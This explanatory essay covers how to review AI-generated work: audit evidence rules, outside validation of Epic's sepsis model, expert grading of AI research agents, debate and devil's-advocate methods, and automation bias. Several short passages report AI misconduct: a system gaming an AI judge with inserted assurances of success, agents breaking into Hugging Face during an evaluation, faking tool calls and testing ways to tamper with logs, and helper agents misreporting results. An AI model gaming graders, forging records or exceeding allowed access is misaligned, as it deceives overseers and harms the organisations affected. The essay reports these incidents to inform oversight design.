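The second row involves two kinds of check that the PCAOB keeps separate. Recalculation checks the arithmetic, while reperformance means independently repeating the whole procedure. Only reperformance could expose a mistake in how the AI filtered the table, and the reviewer would still miss it if they copied the AI's filter.

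Companies often give auditors electronic copies of documents that came from outsiders. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives purchase orders, shipping documents and records of cash received as examples. A recent addition to the standard requires auditors to find out where the company got such information and how it handled it, and then to test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (WICPA, *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments*, 2025). An AI that pastes a passage from a court judgment into its report is in the same position as the company, because the passage comes from outside but reaches the reader through the AI, which could have changed it.

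The ranking is a rule of thumb. The outside source has to be knowledgeable as well as independent, so a stranger's blog post does not outrank a company's ledger.

### Epic's sepsis model and the patients who had sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. It is a statistical model, not a language model, but it shows what we can learn about an output from outcomes. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although Epic had published little independent evidence of how well it worked.

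*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Alerts in a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases, and the model caught 33%, less than twice as many. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

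Epic's own fact sheet listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The Michigan researchers found 0.63, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Part of the gap arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the study's authors accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but argued in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing codes alone give an imprecise definition that means little to hospitals or patients.

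The timing of the scores also mattered. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened. The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. An alert at that point may be correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall. That figure fell to 63% when only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis was used, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

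Results from one hospital system cannot establish how a model performs everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside validations.

Epic released a new model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the project. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can now tune the model on their own past records.

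In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the outside evidence largely supported the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites.

The outcomes still showed problems that the AUROC does not. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered alerts had sepsis. The right threshold also varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so one hospital's setting could fail badly at another. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a routine blood test was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. At Michigan,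 these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Two research questions that experts had already studied

The outcome of new research may not be clear for years, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used graders who had already studied the same questions. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade its answer. These researchers had spent months on the same problem, and the agent could not find their results online.

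One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the examples it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with little technical help beyond a fix for a bug in the software that ran them. But the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and given up on them too early. One tried a few signals for detecting unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference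 "a huge leap".

A check of the logs alone would have missed that the experiments could not answer the research questions, because the papers described the experiments accurately. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve their results. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce every result. Helper agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each mistake by checking their work.

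AI reviewers that saw the finished papers noticed many of the same weaknesses. The agents' built-in reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of the roughly fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the decisive faults alongside many minor ones, and usually gave a "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, and the experiment cannot show whether the built-in reviewer could recognise good research.

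The experts' verdict is also open to question, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software and saw many of the same failures. They also released the reviews, and logs where the original research was public, so that others could check their interpretation.

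### When the evidence is itself unreliable

A generator can mislead a reviewer with genuine records if it chooses which ones the reviewer sees. The reviewer can guard against this by taking a random sample from a list that the generator did not compile. In the invoice case, a sixth of the invoices were missing from the export, so a random sample of 20 from the ledger would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one missing invoice, while a sample from the export could not have included any. Selecting items that look suspicious is also a good way to find errors, but the PCAOB does not let auditors project the results to the remaining items.

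A reviewer can find invented claims by looking for each item of the output in the source, but to find omissions, the reviewer has to look for each item of the source in the output.

AI text can also contaminate the evidence. If an AI report cites a web page that another AI wrote, the citation may be accurate but add no independent support. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in Qwen-AgentWorld, where an AI system had to predict what an agent's tools would return. The system learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Reviewers can reduce the problem by tracing a sample of claims back to records that people or instruments made before the AI started work, and by checking whether sources that seem separate come from the same text.

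Predictions can also affect the outcomes used to evaluate them. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as signs of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although the rate of sepsis at their four sites did not change noticeably when the new model arrived. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, and storing its scores without showing them to clinicians.

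Agents sometimes forge records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from that incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their logs and tested ways to tamper with those logs. A reviewer who relies on logs therefore needs to get them from a system the agent cannot write to. The reviewer can also check a sample of important entries directly with the other party, as auditors do when they write to a bank to confirm a balance. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts at spotting forgeries, but it requires them to do more work when a document looks doubtful.

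Good evidence can take a lot of work to obtain. Each expert in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed days to review one paper, which is why there were only two. Sampling reduces the work, but it is much better at catching common errors than rare ones. Dutta and colleagues checked the accuracy of their data by reviewing 35 random patient records. Even if all 35 were right, an error rate of up to about 8% would still be plausible, because a sample of that size has a 5% chance of missing errors that common. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 records without an error. It therefore makes sense to check every claim that a decision depends on and to sample the rest.

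Even complete, genuine records need interpretation. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same scores.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, which Medicare uses to measure hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, from the CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 |

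A vendor could get the highest AUROC by choosing the Medicare definition of sepsis, which counts fewer than half as many visits as Sepsis-3 does. Doctors could read a random sample of the full patient records and see how often each definition matches their own diagnosis. If two doctors reviewed each record separately, their disagreements would also show how often the records support more than one reading. A hospital still has to decide which definition suits its purpose, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

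## Does asking a reviewer to argue the contrary case find more errors?

A reviewer with the right specification and complete records can still miss a mistake by looking only for signs that the output is right. If the finance director asks someone to check the invoice memo, that person will probably go through it and confirm each step. If the director says to assume the memo is wrong and find out how, the reviewer has to ask what else could have reduced late payments, which leads to the southern office's figures.

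Asking reviewers to look for errors can help, whether they are people or AI systems, but a reviewer who only plays the opponent helps less than one who sincerely disagrees. Some reviewers also invent faults in correct work when asked to look for them.

### How to test a contrary case

1. State the claim precisely. In the memo, it is that the approval policy halved late payments in the northern office.
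2. State the strongest rival explanation, which is that the accounts team's return to full strength halved them.
3. Write down what you would expect to see if the rival were true and the claim false. Late payments should have fallen just as much in the south, which never adopted the policy.
4. Look for it. Late payments halved in the south too.
5. Record every attempt, including those that failed to refute the claim.

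The third step does most of the work, because it picks out evidence on which the two explanations disagree.

The record matters because passing a test supports a claim only if the test had a good chance of exposing a fault. Suppose a test exposes an existing fault with probability *d* and never flags correct work. Passing it multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 1/(1 − *d*). If the odds start at 4 to 1, passing a weak test with *d* = 10% raises the chance that the output is correct from 80% to 82%, while passing a strong test with *d* = 90% raises it to 98%. A reader who sees only "no problems found" cannot tell which kind of test the reviewer ran.

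*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, warns that a verifier that fails to break a claim has not certified it. Some of the simulations in its own adversarial checks used only one random seed, so they could have missed faults that appear with other seeds.

A full record of a reviewer's tests also guards against rejecting a correct output. If a reviewer runs 20 independent tests on a correct output, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone who hears only about that failed test would think the output had failed.

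### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against a plan whether or not they agree with it. Charles Schwenk reviewed the research in 1990 and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

A related method, dialectical inquiry, sets a full rival plan against the original. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that in past research groups performed better with either method than with expert advice without conflict. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer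 to finish their plans.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that a devil's advocate is as useful as a sincere dissenter. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from her book, describes an experiment that compared the two. Each participant decided how much compensation to award in a case, and saw arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high award. In some groups this dissenter appeared to hold the view sincerely, and in others the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and noted which were their own and which repeated what others had said.

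*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes a comparison with sincere dissenters in which the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to reinforce their original view. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. Participants heard either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, opposed to the assigned position or the same as it. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three kinds of devil's advocate. Since this was true even when participants knew that the advocate believed the argument, the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect.

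In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that someone who truly disagrees with you stimulates your thinking, but you can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to. A team that knows the objections are part of the procedure can also wait for them to end and carry on.

These findings are consistent with Schwenk's, because he compared a devil's advocate with none, while Nemeth and her colleagues compared one with a real dissenter. A role-player can be better than no dissenter but less effective than a real one. However, all of these studies concern people making decisions or plans, and none counted how many errors a reviewer found in finished work.

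Sincerity should also matter less when a reviewer reports a test result instead of an argument. Late payments in the south fell by half, regardless of what the reviewer who looked up the figures believed. Someone at the company who already doubts the memo is a good choice of reviewer. If there is no such person, the company can still ask for the figures that would show the memo to be wrong.

Language models, too, argue differently for positions they believe than for positions they are assigned. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges best when defending positions they already favoured. Yet their arguments for the opposite side could be more elaborate and of higher quality, so a polished objection does not show that the model would have raised it without being asked.

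### Successive attempts at refutation

An AI system can also run its own tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that does this, POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses.

POPPER tests a claim by trying to refute the assumption that it is false. For the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signal, the assumption is that the two have no connection. One AI agent proposes something that should be true if there is no connection, such as that ZAP70's activity does not rise and fall with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. This agent is given the names and descriptions of the available data but not the data themselves, so it cannot choose a test based on the result. A model then checks that the test is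 relevant. Another agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no connection.

POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests. An e-value is never negative, and if there is no connection, it averages at most 1. Think of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each test, betting that there is a connection. An e-value of 3 triples the money and an e-value of 0.8 loses a fifth of it. If there is no connection, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. In general, for an error rate α and a product *E* of the e-values so far,

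P(E ≥ 1/α, if there is no connection) ≤ α

For a 5% error rate, the product has to reach 1/0.05, or 20. Suppose three tests give e-values of 3, 0.8 and 10.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 10 | 24 |

The product passes 20 after the third test, so POPPER would accept the claim and stop. Stopping as soon as the product is high enough doesn't raise the error rate, whereas repeating ordinary tests until one succeeds does. The record must include the failures, because leaving out the second result would raise the product to 30 and void the guarantee.

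The p-values in the table follow e = 1/(2√p), the conversion that fits Huang and colleagues' published example. This conversion is strict, turning a p-value of 0.05, which many journals treat as significant, into an e-value of only 2.2.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three collections of hypotheses with a target error rate of 10%. It accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, it accepted 30% or more of the false hypotheses in the two biology collections. When it ran on a different model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one of those two collections. Nine computational biologists who tried one collection did about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long, though the group was too small to reveal a modest difference.

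We can learn little from these error rates about mistakes like the one in the invoice memo. The researchers made false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which destroys every relationship between them. The test therefore showed that POPPER rarely reports noise as a discovery, but not whether it would report a coincidence of timing as a cause. POPPER's guarantee holds only if every null hypothesis it tests would be true if the claim were false. "Late payments did not change in the north after 1 July" fails that condition, because better staffing could have changed them even if the policy had no effect. A system that tested it would get a large e-value and wrongly credit the policy. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, 17% of failures came from tests that broke this condition and 36% from misread p-values.

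### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, who may be a person or another model. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early test in which debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so some of it came from the debaters supplying evidence, which a reviewer who can open the original records already has.

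*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the hidden text. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each answer was right. In one condition the strong model defended its answer alone, and in the other a critic also examined the answer and was free to agree with it.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that averages F1 for right and wrong answers. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers rejected stayed about the same. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge relied on its remarks instead of checking them. In a sample of correct verdicts by one of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B,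 the judge had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one.

Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed almost no verdicts, so a company could ask for one independent critique and save the expense of a full debate. The explanation for why some judges benefited is still tentative because it is based on only five pairs.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development. About half of them held a false belief about the subject beforehand. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser,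 which might be defending either statement, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

That is weaker support for debate than it appears. The debate group started below 50%, so its members could have improved just by guessing more often. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point gap between the final scores could be chance. Majority votes did somewhat better, rising from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, but discussion among the judges brought no further improvement.

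With models as judges, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be chance.

Debate relies on the judge finding true arguments more convincing than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of the answer, AI arguments for false claims persuaded them as much as arguments for true ones. False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only for people who were already confident of the truth. People usually ask for a review when they are unsure, so a judge who only weighs the arguments is poorly placed to tell which side is right.

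Critics can also all be wrong together. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to refute the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a flaw that would let attackers decrypt messages by studying how the software responded to malformed ones. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Invented objections

A false report of a security flaw is an objection to someone else's work, and the software's maintainers have to answer it. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that the software project curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

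*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) measured how often models reject correct code. The researchers gave each model a written requirement and a program that met it. GPT-4o approved 52.4% of the programs in one collection when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when also asked to explain any rejection, and 11.0% when asked for a corrected program as well.

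Jin and Chen's larger study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), added faulty versions of the programs. The table gives results for three of the five models on MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks.

| Model | Right programs rejected: verdict only | Right programs rejected: explanation and fix | Wrong programs accepted: verdict only | Wrong programs accepted: explanation and fix |
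|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% | Near 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o accepted about 19 fewer wrong programs but rejected 267 more correct ones. Suppose it reviewed 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct, with the same error rates. If asked only for a verdict, it would reject about 287 correct outputs and 193 wrong ones, so 40% of its rejections would be justified. If asked for an explanation and a fix, it would reject about 703 correct outputs and all 200 wrong ones, so only 22% of its rejections would be justified. Since 20% of all the outputs are wrong, a rejected output would then be barely more likely to be wrong than one picked at random.

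Jin and Chen did not tell the models to assume a fault, though asking for a fix may hint at one. The effect was much smaller for Claude and Gemini than for GPT-4o, and all three models are now old. Some rejections may also have been reasonable, because a short requirement can have more than one sensible reading and the program counted as correct follows only one.

Models can differ greatly in how often they report faults that don't exist. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 47% of correct database queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33%, and OpenAI's o3-mini flagged none. The test used only 15 queries, too few to rank the models. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment mostly made the opposite error, endorsing wrong answers. They were free to agree, which may have reduced the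 pressure to find fault.

### When an objection should count

Jin and Chen (2026) sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In almost half, the reason given was faulty program logic, often without a testable example. In another 14%, the reason was that the program broke a requirement the model had made up.

They recommend that a reviewer cite the exact requirement that the program breaks and give an input on which it fails. Similarly, an objection to another type of output should count only if it names a broken requirement or evidence that the output contradicts. "The contracts count from the invoice's arrival, and the memo counts from approval" passes this test, but "The analysis may be too simple" does not. Someone still has to look up the clause, since a model can invent that too, but this takes far less time than answering a vague doubt.

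The failing example matters more than the reviewer's diagnosis. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, it described the observable failure correctly in at least 94% of cases but identified the type of fault correctly in only 58% to 71%. A developer who trusted the diagnosis could fix the wrong thing.

Jin and Chen tested only parts of this advice in 2025, when they asked models to list the requirements and then check the code against each one. The share of correct programs that GPT-4o approved rose from 52.4% to 72.0% on one collection but fell from 63.7% to 48.3% on another. The study used only correct programs, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%.

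In a 2026 experiment, when a model rejected a program and offered a fix, a filter ran both versions on a set of tests and generally overturned the rejection if the original passed. On MBPP, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, with only a small rise in incorrect programs accepted. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests. A company reviewing new code often won't have such tests, and the result would then depend on tests written by a model.

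The rule would also exclude some good objections if a company applied it too literally. For example, a reviewer might notice that nobody has said whether disputed invoices should count as late. The memo breaks no requirement and no record contradicts it, but the answer could change the figure. *Theorist Toolbox* treats every finding from its AI verifier as a lead for a person to investigate, which suits such cases. Instead of rejecting the memo, a reviewer with the authority to stop it can send the question to whoever is responsible for the definition and hold the figure until they answer.

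## What powers does a reviewer need, and why do reviews turn into routine approval?

A reviewer who finds a fault in the invoice memo can hold the memo back only if the company lets them. If the northern office's manager can send it to the finance director anyway, the objection is only advice. Reviewers need several other powers, and lacking one can make the rest useless.

| Power | What goes wrong without it | In the invoice memo |
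|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | The reviewer can check only what the generator supplied | Nobody opens the ledger |
| Time | The reviewer checks whatever is quickest to check | The reviewer recalculates 4% and never gets to the contracts |
| Competence | The reviewer sees the fault and doesn't recognise it | The reviewer notices two date columns and doesn't know that the choice matters |
| Protection from the generator's owner | The reviewer softens or drops an unwelcome finding | The reviewer's next promotion depends on the northern office's manager |
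| Right to block release | The owner reads the objection and carries on | The director extends the policy while the question is still open |
| Route of appeal | A mistaken objection stops good work | The reviewer misreads a contract, and nobody can overrule them |

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the built-in reviewer could not block a paper, so the agents could finish papers it had never recommended accepting.

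If reviewers can block a release, there should be a way to appeal, because reviewers make mistakes and some AI reviewers reject a lot of correct work. Someone who doesn't depend on the release should decide the appeal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits that can stop a release at an AI company, with appeals to a separate review board. The restrictions stay in force while the board decides. Otherwise an owner in a hurry could appeal every objection and release the work in the meantime.

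### Effective challenge in US banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

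Under SR 11-7, the staff who validated a model generally had not developed it, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the validation, but an independent party had to review that work critically and carry out further checks. One measure of the quality of validation was what the bank did about the problems reviewers found.

The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but loosens much of the guidance around it.

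| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge requires | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no role in the model and no stake in the result | No particular group; quality depends on rigour and effectiveness, not on organisational structure |
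| How often banks review a model | At least once a year | It depends on the model and its use |

SR 26-2 also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its own governance. A bank therefore has federal guidance on validating a conventional credit-scoring model but not on validating a chatbot that drafts credit memos. The footnote may change less than it seems to, because both versions of the guidance define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which would exclude much of what a language model writes anyway. A bank can still apply the principle of effective challenge to an AI-written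 memo, but it would have to do so voluntarily.

### Rigour or structure

Some arguments for relaxing structural separation are reasonable. Supervisors can check an organisation chart much more easily than the quality of an analysis, so a rule about structure can lead banks to improve the chart instead of the analysis. A separate validation department may also know too little about a model to find its real weaknesses. In a small bank, only two people may understand a particular method, and a strict rule could prevent the better qualified one from helping with the review.

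The case against also starts from the fact that rigour is hard to see. A bank may not learn that a validation was poor until the model fails, but anyone can find out beforehand that the validator reports to the head of development. That validator might do excellent work on nine models and yield to pressure on the tenth because a large product launch depends on it. Averaging rigour across all ten would hide the problem. SR 26-2 warns of conflicts of interest when the people who develop and validate models have different reporting lines and incentives, but it leaves the remedy to the bank.

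A bank that can measure how many faults its validators catch and what happens after they object has less need to rely on organisational separation. Without those measurements, separation is a crude safeguard, but outsiders can check that it exists. In either case, separation does not make validators more competent.

### Physicians with flawed advice

A reviewer with all six powers may still not use them because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

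*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

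Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participating physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and the other group averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-recommendation group's first-choice diagnoses were also correct less often, by 18.3 percentage points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, the scores on those cases must have been about 28 points lower.

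This gap probably overstates automation bias, because the control group had correct advice on every case. A physician who noticed and ignored the planted errors would still have lacked correct advice on three cases, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group without AI advice would have separated the two effects.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this problem by recording what pathology experts thought before they saw the advice. They estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Because the AI wasn't wrong in all 560, the experts must have switched to a wrong answer in more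 than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Expertise helps reviewers catch wrong AI outputs, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

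### Why reviewers stop looking

Trust can lead a reviewer to skip the evidence altogether. The reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) appear to have been language models. Some were told that the drafter made mistakes 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure reach the client in 22.5% of briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate looked something up in all 40 of their reviews and let no wrong figures through. Every reviewer who looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the misinformed reviewers could have found the errors they missed if they had looked.

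By the experiment's accounting, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs. The reviewer saved time while someone else would have had to do the repairs, which is one reason a busy reviewer might check too little.

Objecting also takes more work than approving. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not fall.

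Advising reviewers to support each objection with a broken requirement and a failing example may discourage some sound objections that take time to document. Letting reviewers hold an output while someone looks into a doubt would reduce that risk.

The kind of error mattered far more than the instructions. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those they had to apply the definitions to recognise. The false acceptance rate for these errors was therefore 69%, even though the definitions, which served as the specification, were at the bottom of every screen. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only £0.75. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, but Beck and colleagues did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about those people may explain the difference.

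### A warning light for the reviewer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases again contained planted errors. For half of the physicians, the screen also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and the average of ratings by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

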